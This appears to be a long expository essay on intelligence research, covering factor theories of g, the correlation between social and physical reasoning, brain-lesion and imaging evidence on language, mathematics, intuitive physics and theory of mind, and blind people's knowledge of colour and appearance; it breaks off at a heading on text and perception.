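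In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone replaced the general factor, *g*, with seven primary mental abilities, which he took to be unrelated. But a reanalysis showed that a general factor could explain his results equally well. He later allowed the abilities to correlate, which meant *g* could return as the factor behind those correlations.

The dispute lasted because the correlations between test scores were moderate. As Bryan and Mayer (2021) point out in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, correlations near 1 would have settled it in Spearman's favor and correlations near 0 in his opponents' favor, but the averages were about 0.30 to 0.50.

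Most psychologists now use a compromise based on the hierarchy in John Carroll's 1993 survey of decades of factor analyses. Narrow skills such as mental rotation are at the bottom, broad abilities are in the middle, and *g* is at the top. Current versions list 10 to 15 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, which is the ability to work out abstract relations without relying on earlier learning, and crystallised knowledge, which is what a person has learned about the world.

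*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first factor in people's test scores usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance. It also reports that the *g* from one set of tests correlates at more than 0.95 with the *g* from another set built by different psychologists. This is good evidence that *g* does not depend on one psychologist's choice of puzzles. But the first factor in the invented tests accounted for 57.5 percent of the variance, which is within the usual range, even though those tests had group factors larger than their general factor.

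### Three explanations without a general ability

The same paper distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of the correlations, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that would cause them. Hardly anyone disputes that psychometric *g* exists. At least three theories explain it without assuming psychological *g*.

Godfrey Thomson proposed the oldest of them soon after Spearman's paper. He suggested that the mind consists of many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, each varying from person to person independently of the others, and every test uses 500 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 250 bonds, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. In a set of 20 tests, almost certainly no bond would be common to all 20, yet the set would show a strong general factor and even pass Spearman's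 test with the four correlations.

Mutualism explains the positive manifold by proposing that abilities help each other develop. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, for example, and reading then teaches the child more words. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) adapts equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another. In a simplified case with two abilities, suppose that each grows to a limit of its own plus a fifth of the other's final level. If the two limits are unrelated and vary equally from child to child, the adult abilities will correlate at about 0.38.

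*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) revised Thomson's idea using research on working memory, the system that briefly holds and manipulates information. In this theory, a test item requires some processes that serve only one domain, such as knowing what words mean, and some executive processes that serve many domains, such as keeping attention on the goal or ignoring a tempting wrong answer. Scores on different tests correlate mainly because the tests require some of the same executive processes. The theory still includes no general ability, because no single process is necessary for every item on every test, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains.

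The theory also differs from Thomson's in how weaknesses combine. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, a person can make up for one weak process within a domain by using others from the same domain, but cannot make up for a weak executive process in this way. Someone who loses track of the goal on half of all items can solve at most about half of them, however large their vocabulary. A weak executive process therefore lowers scores on tests that otherwise have little in common.

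These theories can all produce the same table of correlations, so scores collected on a single occasion do not separate them well. Testing the same children repeatedly would be more informative. If mutualism is right, a child who is ahead in vocabulary at eight should gain more in reasoning by ten than a classmate who reasoned equally well at eight but knew fewer words. If one underlying capacity drives both abilities, being ahead in vocabulary should give no extra help once psychologists account for that capacity.

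Experiments can test process overlap more directly by interfering with one process at a time. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that people did worse on a hard test of abstract patterns when a second task also occupied their executive processes. Occupying their short-term memory for sounds or images did not have this effect. Kovacs and Conway would expect this result, but it comes from only one kind of test, and a follower of Spearman could reply that executive control is *g*. A more decisive experiment would find an executive process that matters for many tests but not all, since a general ability should affect every test.

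Kovacs and Conway conclude in *What Is IQ?* that an IQ score is an index. A cost-of-living index goes up when rents and food prices go up, but it does not cause those increases. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to their theory, suggests that *g* may be an index of many separate features of the brain and yet, at the level of psychology, a real trait that affects how people do on tests. If so, both sides could be right, since psychologists could treat *g* as one capacity while biologists treat it as many.

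If mutualism is right, the positive manifold comes from transfer between the four domains, and a mind that developed in only one would get no help from the others. If process overlap is right, the domains share some mental processes, and each also needs others of its own.

### People and things

Most classic test sets contain words, numbers and shapes, but very little about other people. Social reasoning could therefore be quite separate from *g* without anyone noticing. Bryan and Mayer searched for every peer-reviewed study that correlated a test of reasoning about people with another ability test. They found 87 studies, with 24,627 participants and 2,322 correlations.

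Bryan and Mayer counted three abilities as people-centred. Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions. Personal intelligence is the ability to understand personality, and social intelligence includes reading people's intentions and knowing how to behave. They accepted only tests with right and wrong answers, which excluded questionnaires where people rate their own sensitivity. In one typical test, people look at photographs of the area around the eyes and choose the word that best describes what each person is feeling or thinking.

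They classed fluid reasoning, spatial ability and mathematics as thing-centred, and verbal abilities as mixed, because people use words to talk about both. These are the average correlations:

| | People-centred | Mixed | Thing-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-centred | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Mixed | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Thing-centred | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Every average correlation is positive, so reasoning about people is part of the positive manifold, but it correlates only weakly with reasoning about things. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two tests have in common. That share is about 55 percent for two thing-centred tests and about 8 percent for a people-centred and a thing-centred test. This fits the pattern Thorndike described in 1920.

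Poor tests could produce a similar gap, since random errors in scores make correlations look weaker than they are. Psychologists measure this problem with a test's reliability, which is 1 for a test without random error. The tests of social intelligence had an average reliability of only 0.63, and one had a reliability of 0.10. Bryan and Mayer therefore corrected every correlation. For example, if a social test with a reliability of 0.63 correlates at 0.20 with a pattern test whose reliability is 0.85, the correction divides 0.20 by the square root of 0.63 × 0.85 and gives 0.27. This removes the effect of random error but does not help if a test measures the wrong thing.

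Some of the social tests seem to measure the wrong thing. They correlated less with tests of emotional intelligence (0.23) than with fluid reasoning (0.30). They also correlated at 0.38 with short-term memory, while emotional and personal intelligence had almost no correlation with it, though few people took the memory tests. Emotional and personal intelligence correlated with each other at 0.70, but that figure comes from only three correlations. "Social generality" may be several abilities, or researchers may not yet have a good test of it.

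Verbal ability may fall in the middle because verbal reasoning has something in common with both reasoning about people and reasoning about things. Its position could also reflect the fact, which Bryan and Mayer acknowledge, that people need words to understand the questions in both kinds of test. A person who reads faces well but does not know the word "pensive" will lose a mark on the test with the eyes.

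Of the 87 studies, 58 used university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. A narrow range of ability usually lowers correlations, so the correlation between reasoning about people and reasoning about things may be somewhat stronger among people in general.

### Emotional intelligence in the hierarchy

*Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) reported a much closer link between emotional intelligence and *g*. The researchers gave 688 students at colleges and community colleges three tests for each of five traditional abilities, including mathematical reasoning and visual processing, and two tests each for perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. A model that placed emotional intelligence among the broad abilities under *g* fitted the scores adequately. In this model, emotional intelligence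 correlated with *g* at 0.80.

This loading of 0.80 is far above Bryan and Mayer's average correlation of 0.29, mainly because the two figures measure different things. Bryan and Mayer averaged correlations between individual tests, and each test includes a skill peculiar to it, such as reading eyes in photographs. MacCann and colleagues' model first extracts what the emotion tests share and then relates that common part to *g*. If another broad ability also had a loading of 0.80, the model would imply a correlation of 0.64 between that ability and emotional intelligence. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, which covers a new version of the best-known emotion test, gives a similar figure of about 0.60 for correlations between emotional intelligence and other broad abilities in such models.

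MacCann and colleagues used the original version of that test. Its scoring is controversial because it can count the most common answer as correct, so a high score may reflect conformity more than insight. In *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019) therefore repeated the analysis with different tests. They gave 830 people, most of them women, three emotion tests, a verbal reasoning test and a test that involved continuing series of letters and numbers.

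A model with a single factor behind every item fitted these scores badly. A model that placed emotional intelligence under *g* as a separate ability, with a loading of 0.70, fitted well. A model with five correlated factors and no *g* also fitted well, so the scores can be described either way, as with the four invented tests. MacCann and colleagues also found that correlated factors without *g* fitted adequately. Both studies are better evidence that emotional reasoning is partly distinct than that a general ability underlies it.

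Even the loading of 0.70 needs careful interpretation, because Evans and colleagues had to assume that *g* accounts for all of the verbal reasoning factor to make their model work. This makes *g* and verbal reasoning the same thing in their analysis. The emotion tests also correlated more highly with verbal reasoning (0.39 to 0.50) than with the letter and number series (0.28 to 0.35), but they consist largely of written questions about emotional situations. Thorndike's complaint that a real test of social intelligence needs live people applies to most of this research.

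### Spatial and mechanical ability

Tests of physical reasoning fit the manifold better. Bryan and Mayer found that fluid reasoning, spatial ability and mathematics correlated with one another at 0.68 to 0.77. In their earlier work with factor models, the average was 0.69. Someone who is good at imagining how a shape will look when rotated is therefore likely to be good at mathematics too. That person is likely to have only a slight advantage in understanding emotions, since spatial ability correlated with emotional intelligence at 0.17.

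These results support a division between people and things better than they support four separate domains. People's scores in mathematics and spatial reasoning correlate much more closely with each other than either does with social reasoning. But a correlation of 0.74 still leaves almost half of the variance unshared. One rival to Carroll's hierarchy, by Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard, also includes the mental rotation of images as a separate main branch under *g*.

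Most spatial tests use drawings, but a few older ones use real objects. The Wechsler test for adults, one of the most widely used IQ tests, has asked people to assemble puzzle pieces into a familiar object and to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. In a set of Scottish results, these two tasks correlated at 0.58, but the puzzle correlated with vocabulary at only 0.32. The puzzle's loading on *g*, general ability as this test measures it, was 0.56, against 0.83 for vocabulary. Puzzle performance was therefore related to general ability, but less strongly than vocabulary was.

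Doing a jigsaw is still very different from working in an unfamiliar kitchen. Thorndike's contemporaries had people reassemble a lock, which involves force, fit and the order of steps, but such hands-on tests are slower and more expensive to give than a page of drawings. The close link between mathematics and spatial ability may therefore hold for the geometry of objects but be weaker for their other properties. Researchers would need large samples of people who had taken both kinds of test to find out.

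### Why a factor is not a part of the mind

Factor analysis works only on differences between people. If everyone in a sample had equally good memory, memory would not appear as a factor, even if every question required it. Factor analysis would also miss a reasoning system that worked equally well in everyone.

A strong *g* need not come from a general ability, because good health or better schooling could improve several separate abilities at once. A psychologist can therefore say that a woman scores high on *g* compared with other people, but not that *g* makes up half of her mind.

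The same limit applies to the group factors. A correlation of 0.29 between reasoning about people and reasoning about things shows that many people are noticeably better at one than at the other. But nearly everyone who takes these tests can hold a conversation, count change, carry a full cup and tell when a friend is upset. The scores compare how well people do such things, so they don't show what a mind without one of these abilities would be like.

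## What brains, patients, children and apes show

A stroke can leave a person unable to follow a simple sentence but still able to do long division. Researchers have combined studies of such patients with brain scans and tests of apes and young children to find out whether the same systems handle language, mathematics, physical reasoning and understanding other people. The results suggest that language and understanding people each rely on a separate system. Mathematics and physical reasoning have more in common, because both rely partly on brain areas that respond to hard problems of many kinds.

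### What a double dissociation can show

Suppose a patient can still count change after a brain injury but can no longer do algebra. The two skills may depend on different parts of the brain, or algebra may just be harder. If both depend on a single capacity, an injury that halves it could leave enough for counting change but not for algebra. A dissociation in one direction is therefore weak evidence that two skills depend on separate capacities.

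A second patient who can do algebra but cannot count change makes a single capacity much less plausible, because a general loss should not remove the easier skill and spare the harder one. Together the two patients show a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists have long treated as strong evidence for separate mechanisms.

Suitable patients are rare, however, so many studies describe only a handful. A researcher who searches a large group for the patients with the most uneven scores will also find some whose scores differ by chance. Patients also compensate, so years after a stroke someone may do sums by a slow method that healthy people never use, or with parts of the brain that have taken over from the damaged ones.

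The invented robot clerks with one reasoning engine and two rulebooks show another limit. Tearing up the accounts rulebook impairs only their accounting, and tearing up the quarrels rulebook impairs only their handling of quarrels. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet the same engine does the reasoning in both jobs. A double dissociation shows that each ability needs something the other does not, but not how much they share. To find a shared engine, researchers have to look for damage that lowers performance on many different tasks.

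Scans of healthy people avoid the problem of compensation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, which rises where nerve cells are more active. But it shows only that an area is active during a task, and the person might be able to do the task without that area. The evidence from scans and injuries is therefore most convincing when the two agree.

### Three men who could still calculate

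Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (*Agrammatic but numerate*, 2005) tested three men in their fifties who had severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. All three had suffered large injuries to the left side of the brain at least three years earlier. They could match many single words to pictures but could only guess at sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man".

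Order matters in arithmetic too, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. The men did well on such problems:

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences matched to pictures (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtractions in either order (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions in either order (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

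The sums with brackets resemble sentences with one clause inside another. Ignoring the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and working from left to right gives 24 instead of 6. The men made only four, one and two mistakes of this kind. When S.O. was asked for numbers that kept growing but never reached the next whole number, he wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on.

Unequal difficulty doesn't explain this well, because a sum with brackets is hardly easier than a five-word sentence. But three men are a small sample, and S.O. had been a university professor with advanced skill in mathematics. He still got only 11 of 20 ordinary divisions right.

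Varley and colleagues saw two ways to interpret the result. Language and mathematics may each have their own machinery for handling structure, or they may share one mechanism, which the injuries cut off from language but not from numerals. The men's scores cannot rule out a shared mechanism.

Other patients lose both language and arithmetic. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a review, describes a study that compared 28 healthy people with 14 who had a progressive disease that damages language. The patients could still recognise numerals and compare quantities fairly well but were much worse at calculation, and the difference between the groups in overall number skills remained after the researchers allowed for language. *Beyond language*, on the same disease, connects these problems with number processing in the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain. Damage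 that reaches two neighbouring systems could therefore explain why aphasia and poor arithmetic often occur together. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* adds that exact and approximate number skills relate to language differently.

### Language and the rest of thought

Arithmetic is one of several abilities that can survive severe aphasia. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) collects cases of people who could no longer use words or grammar properly but could still reason logically, plan, find their way and work out causes. Two members of Varley's team had earlier tested a man who had lost his grammar. They showed him a familiar container with something unexpected inside, and he understood that someone who hadn't seen inside would expect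 the usual contents.

Language can also survive when reasoning is impaired, so fluent speech doesn't guarantee that a person reasons well. Some people have trouble reasoning after brain damage but keep full command of language, and schizophrenia can disturb thought while leaving language largely intact.

Brain scans support the same division. Researchers first find each person's language areas by comparing brain responses to sentences and to something similar but meaningless, such as lists of made-up words. They then measure activity in those areas while the person does other tasks. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language areas are largely inactive during mathematics, formal logic, reading computer code and thinking about what others believe.

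Formal logic is the most surprising of these, because people usually learn it through arguments in words. Yet logical problems activate the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of demanding tasks, including mathematics and keeping several things in mind. This supports both sides of the dispute, because logic looks separate from language but shares brain areas with other hard thinking.

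Most of this evidence is about adults, who may have needed language to learn what they can now do without it. Fedorenko and colleagues respond partly with evidence from deaf children whose hearing parents did not know a sign language. Some of these children spent years with little or no language and could still learn mathematics and reason about causes. But the lack of language harmed many aspects of their thinking and delayed some kinds of reasoning.

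Spelke proposes that language combines what separate systems represent. If adults needed language each time they did this, severe aphasia should leave them unable to combine information from different domains, and Fedorenko and colleagues argue that it does not. The proposal could still be true of childhood. The cases also don't refute Rothschild's claim that language carries knowledge of every subject. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves call language a powerful tool for passing on knowledge, and people can use what they learned through language without thinking in sentences, as when they cook from a recipe they have learned.

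Watumull disputes their conclusion in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts and serves mainly for communicating with oneself. His argument, though, rests on aesthetics and linguistic theory. A kind of reasoning that reliably activates the language areas and disappears in severe aphasia would be stronger evidence against the conclusion. Fedorenko and colleagues allow that such reasoning may exist but know of no example.

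### Mathematicians in the scanner

People might use language more in research mathematics than in long division. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of equal standing from other fields. The participants heard short statements and had four seconds to judge whether each was true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about algebra, analysis, geometry or topology, and others were about general knowledge, such as what happened to debtors in ancient Greece.

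The mathematicians judged 63 percent of the mathematical statements and 65 percent of the general-knowledge statements correctly, so the two sets were about equally hard for them. The other academics got 64 percent of the general-knowledge statements right but only 37 percent of the mathematical ones, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing.

In the mathematicians, all four branches of mathematics activated the same areas on both sides of the brain. These areas overlapped with those that both groups used for simple sums and for recognising numerals, but hardly at all with those for understanding sentences or for general knowledge. Amalric and Dehaene conclude that advanced mathematics builds on old brain circuits for number and space rather than on language.

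The areas also overlap with the multiple-demand network, so the mathematical statements might just have required more effort. Amalric and Dehaene checked this by comparing the mathematical statements each mathematician found easy with the general-knowledge statements the same person found difficult. The easy mathematics still produced more activity in these areas.

This check deals with difficulty but not with the kind of thinking involved. People mostly remember whether Greek debtors became slaves, but they may have to work out whether a statement in topology is true. The areas could therefore serve any reasoning that combines abstract parts step by step. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* offers some support for this. Participants listened to patterns made of two sounds, and the areas they used for calculation responded to how complex the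 patterns were, although the patterns had nothing to do with geometry. These areas may therefore also process structured material outside mathematics.

Mathematics may also involve several abilities. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes brain scans of 28 adults doing mental arithmetic. An area called the angular gyrus was most active when they reported remembering an answer, and a wider network was active when they reported calculating it. But the angular gyrus is evidently not always necessary for multiplication, because two of Varley's three patients had extensive damage to it and could still multiply. S.O., the patient who had the most trouble multiplying, had an intact angular gyrus.

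The study of mathematicians also cannot show how their brains came to differ. Ansari, a neuroscientist outside the project, says in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?* that learning arithmetic may prepare people for advanced mathematics, or that expertise may change how a person does arithmetic. He suggests teaching advanced concepts to non-mathematicians and scanning them as they learn.

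### Falling towers and bouncing dots

Intuitive physics is the everyday judgement of how objects will move, fall, support each other or collide. In *Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference*, Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues (2016) looked for the brain regions involved by showing 12 people videos of unstable towers of coloured blocks. In one task, the viewers judged where most of the blocks would land. In the other, they judged whether the tower had more blue or yellow blocks. The two tasks used the same videos and were equally difficult, but 11 regions responded more when people judged where the blocks would land.

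Guessing where blocks will land also requires people to imagine the future, which counting colours does not. So in another experiment the same people watched two moving dots, which either bounced off things like billiard balls or appeared to interact like people. One dot vanished for the last two seconds, and the viewers had to imagine its path. Both versions required prediction, but five of the 11 regions responded more to the physical version. In an older set of scans, 65 people had watched short films without any task. The response in similar regions largely followed how much physical action other people saw in the films, and films of objects produced the strongest response.

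Fischer and colleagues compared these physics regions with the multiple-demand network, which they located with two memory tasks, one spatial and one verbal. About 45 percent of the physics regions responded to both memory tasks. The overall patterns of activity were similar, but they differed reliably. The physics regions also resemble areas for planning actions and using tools. Some patients who can no longer use familiar tools also struggle to see how a new tool would work.

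Kean, Fung and colleagues, in *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations*, repeated the tower experiment in 2025 with 40 people. They found the same regions and another small one at the front of the brain's left side. In the 29 people who also did a spatial memory task, the multiple-demand network responded only slightly more to the physics question than to the colour question. The difference was much larger in the physics regions, although most of those also responded to the memory task. The physics and language areas did not overlap. Kean and colleagues also mention two people with severe aphasia who could tell which part had made a complicated chain-reaction machine fail.

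Test scores support the same conclusion. In *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues (2023) gave people several physics tasks with very different scenes. People who did well on one tended to do well on the others, and a single ability distinct from spatial reasoning explained the scores well. This adds to the suspicion that spatial tests that use drawings miss part of physical reasoning.

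Some of the physics regions seem to represent quantities needed for such predictions. Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, could tell from activity in these regions whether an object was heavy or light, even when the scene, the material or the friction changed. *Inferring occluded projectile motion changes connectivity within a visuo-fronto-parietal network* reviews evidence that early visual areas also contribute to these predictions, perhaps by forming an image of the hidden event.

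The evidence has two weaknesses. Much of it comes from a few connected laboratories that use similar methods, and Nancy Kanwisher co-wrote both tower studies and the study of mass. The tasks also had people in the scanner watch objects rather than handle them, as they would when pulling a plate from under a stack of cups.

### People, and Williams syndrome

Thinking about other people activates another set of areas, the theory-of-mind network, which includes a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Researchers often locate the network using two kinds of short story, one about a person whose belief is no longer true and one about a photograph of a scene that has since changed. Both require the reader to distinguish an outdated representation from reality, but the stories about beliefs activate the network more. Fedorenko and colleagues report that it does not respond to language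 as such or to demanding tasks of other kinds.

They also report that the multiple-demand network does not respond to social reasoning, which would make it less general than its name suggests. But this may be because the tasks were too easy, since most adults have little trouble following a story about a mistaken belief. Working out why negotiations between three rivals collapsed might well require the network, but such problems are harder to test in a scanner.

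The division is also less clear when people watch events that violate their expectations. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* found that many of 42 regions, including some in the multiple-demand network, responded more to either people-like agents or objects. But some surprises activated both physical and psychological regions. An agent moving in a straight line is surprising only if its path goes through a solid wall, and to notice this a viewer has to combine the agent's goal with the knowledge that walls block movement.

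Williams syndrome offers a test of whether the two kinds of understanding can be impaired separately. This rare genetic disorder results from the loss of about 25 genes on chromosome 7. *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* gives a mean IQ of about 60, with a range from 20 to 106. People with the syndrome usually have much better language than would be expected from that mean, but they have serious trouble with space, for example when they draw or when they imagine an object from another side.

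In 2017 Frederik Kamps and colleagues gave one task about physical events and one about people's minds to adults with Williams syndrome and to people of the same mental age, meaning a similar overall level of ability. Relative to the comparison group, the adults with Williams syndrome did worse on the physical task than on the one about minds. Low general ability should have affected both groups alike, so this is evidence that understanding of the physical world can be impaired separately.

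The uneven scores may reflect poor spatial skills rather than poor physical reasoning, because a person who cannot keep track of positions in space will also predict collisions badly. *Developmental changes in mental rotation ability and visual perspective-taking* lists impairments in mental imagery and in perceiving motion across a scene, either of which could have this effect. Mitko and Fischer (2020), in *When it all falls down*, found that physical prediction and spatial skill were related but separable in healthy adults. That finding does not establish which skill is impaired in Williams syndrome.

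The history of research on Williams syndrome also gives reason to be cautious about neat dissociations between abilities. *Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome* describes how the neuroscientist Ursula Bellugi studied three adolescents with the syndrome in the 1980s, including a 14-year-old girl called Crystal. Their spatial skills were poor but their language seemed intact, so the syndrome became a favourite example of separate mental abilities. Later European studies found that the language of people with the syndrome was not completely intact. Because the genes affect the brain from the start, the adult brain may be organised differently throughout, rather than being a normal brain with one part missing.

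A full double dissociation would also need people with poor social understanding but a normal understanding of physics. Maróthi and Kéri (2014), in *Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology (“theory of mind”) in offspring of mothers with psychoses*, found something like this in 28 children of mothers with schizophrenia. After adjusting for IQ, these children did worse than 29 other children at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, but not at physical puzzles. Only the puzzle scores rose with IQ. Because the two studies used different tests on very different people, together they suggest a double dissociation but don't establish one.

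### Apes and infants

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to more than a hundred chimpanzees, about thirty orangutans and about a hundred children aged two and a half. The physical tests included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tests included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and using a pointing gesture to find food.

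The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests. On the social tests, the children got about twice as many right as either kind of ape. If people had simply evolved more of one general capacity, the children should have been ahead on both. But the children already had some language, and having a human experimenter may have helped them read the social cues.

Herrmann and colleagues argued that early social skill lets children learn everything else from the people around them, so that by school age they also do far better than apes on physical and numerical problems. On this account, the domains start out separate, and social skill then helps children develop the others. A defender of the one-capacity view could accept this as evidence of transfer, but the transfer depends on teachers who already know about tools and numbers.

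Spelke and Katherine Kinzler use the term core knowledge for the specialised systems, such as those for objects and numbers, that Spelke thinks people start with. They propose that other animals share these systems to some extent. Each system has its own limits, which researchers use to tell the systems apart. For example, infants can follow only about three separate objects at once, but they can distinguish much larger groups if the number of items differs enough.

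The ages at which infants develop particular expectations give some support for an early system for objects. According to Fischer and colleagues' summary of the research, infants of three or four months treat objects as solid wholes that continue to exist over time. By five months most can tell a liquid from a solid by how it moves, and by eight months they know which blocks must be attached for a structure to stay up. They begin to take rough account of where an object's weight lies only at about 12 months.

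This gradual progress suggests that experience adds a good deal to what infants start with. Infants also learn about causes sooner when researchers help them act on objects earlier, which fits the view that action corrects mistakes about the physical world. Development is not always steady, however. Kean and colleagues note that toddlers do worse than expected on some tests of solidity and support, perhaps because language is changing how they represent objects, but the cause is disputed.

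### Damage to the multiple-demand network

The best evidence for a shared capacity comes from people with damage to the multiple-demand network. Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues measured how much of this network each patient had lost and used other tests to estimate the patient's intelligence before the injury. Patients who had lost more of the network showed a larger drop in fluid reasoning. In 2018 they reported that damage to the language areas did not have this effect, but did make patients worse at producing words quickly. The patients had many different injuries, so the result does not depend on one or two unusual cases.

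A shared reasoning capacity should make this kind of damage possible, since fluid reasoning helps people solve unfamiliar problems in many subjects. The damage also fits Kovacs and Conway's theory, in which executive processes serve many domains without being a general ability. The network might carry out several such processes in neighbouring regions, so an injury large enough to have a noticeable effect would usually disrupt more than one.

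The findings therefore fit a mixture of shared and specialized capacities. Language and theory of mind have their own brain areas, while the multiple-demand network contributes to mathematics, logic and much of physical reasoning. Physical reasoning also seems to use some additional areas, but the evidence for areas that serve only mathematics is weaker. The test scores show a similar division between reasoning about people and reasoning about things.

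Fischer and colleagues compare the physics regions to a graphics processor, a chip designed for drawing images. It also suits other jobs that need the same sort of computation, such as training neural networks, but is little help in running a word processor. Brain areas may likewise specialise in a kind of computation rather than a subject. If so, the divisions between competences need not match those between language, mathematics, objects and people.

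Separate areas in adults also do not show that each domain needs its own way of learning, because a single way of learning could produce specialised areas if different parts of the brain received different experience. Amalric and Dehaene found that mathematicians respond more strongly than other academics to written formulas in an area that recognises symbols, and less strongly to faces in another part of the same region, though they treat the difference with caution. A later study, *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene, 2018), found that blind mathematicians use much the same network as sighted ones, along with parts of the brain that normally serve vision.

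## What can be learned without sight or touch

People born blind learn much of what sighted people know about how things look, and so do language models that have only processed text. Both cases bear on the third premise of the grounding argument, that one connection to the world does not supply what another would. Other connections supply much of what sight would teach about appearance. The evidence is weaker for bodily movement, and most of it comes from asking for judgements, which is a poor test of whether someone can handle an object.

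### Sorting animals by name

Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has run several studies of what people born blind know about appearance. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind and two sighted groups, of 20 and 35. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. Blind participants had cards in Braille. The researchers calculated how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, then correlated the results:

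| | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The values in the first column are higher than those in the second because averaging removes individual quirks. The gap between blind and sighted individuals could be due to chance for shape, but it was large for colour. Sighted people grouped flamingos with pigs and polar bears with swans, while blind people made no such groups.

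Participants also put animals in order of size and height. The average orders were nearly identical in the blind and sighted groups, but individual blind people often made coarser distinctions. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* gives an example from the study, in which both groups judged elephants and rhinos larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

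### Inference and description

The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might suppose yellow was a texture. On this view, blind people's knowledge of appearance would come from remembering other people's descriptions. Kim and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how consistently sighted participants described their piles. On an index that rises when people use fewer words and agree on them, colour scored 0.47, texture 0.17 and shape 0.11. Blind people did worst on colour, although they should have done best on it if they mainly remembered descriptions.

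Kim and colleagues propose that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. Blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. When they sorted animals by colour, their piles correlated weakly with how closely the animals are related (0.21), while sighted participants' piles did not (0.03). Related animals often share a skin type but can differ in colour, as polar bears and grizzly bears do.

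Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) state their objection in their title, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. If they are right, colour is a poor test, because blind people cannot remember descriptions they never hear. Kim and colleagues measured how consistently people name colours when asked, which may have little to do with how often people mention colours unprompted. For example, someone who says that an elephant blocked the road has no reason to add that it was grey.

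Blind people learn some colours as plain facts. Most know that school buses are yellow, as Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, and nobody could deduce that from what a bus is for. But the researchers also found good evidence that blind people infer some things about colour. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours would suit the purpose of only one object in each pair.

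Blind individuals' estimates of objects' colourfulness correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted individuals. In both groups, the estimates closely followed separate ratings of how much colourfulness would help each object do its job. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children, and that colours catch children's attention. This participant used an understanding of people to work out how an object looks, filling a gap in knowledge of the physical world.

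People can also make inferences about objects that nobody could have described to them before. In a 2021 study by Kim, Bedny and others, participants heard about invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and judged how likely another one was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people gave identical judgements, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way*.

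Even people who cannot see have some associations that seem to come from the senses. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from early in life also judged red heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

Blind people can still touch and hear, however, so a blind child who has stroked a cat and held a toy elephant has some direct evidence about shape and fur. Colour is a cleaner test because it can't be felt or heard, and the results are mixed. Blind people know that red is more like orange than like green, but in one study only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did. The blind participants had a better grasp of how colours are related and what colours are for than of which object has which colour.

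### How text carries traces of perception

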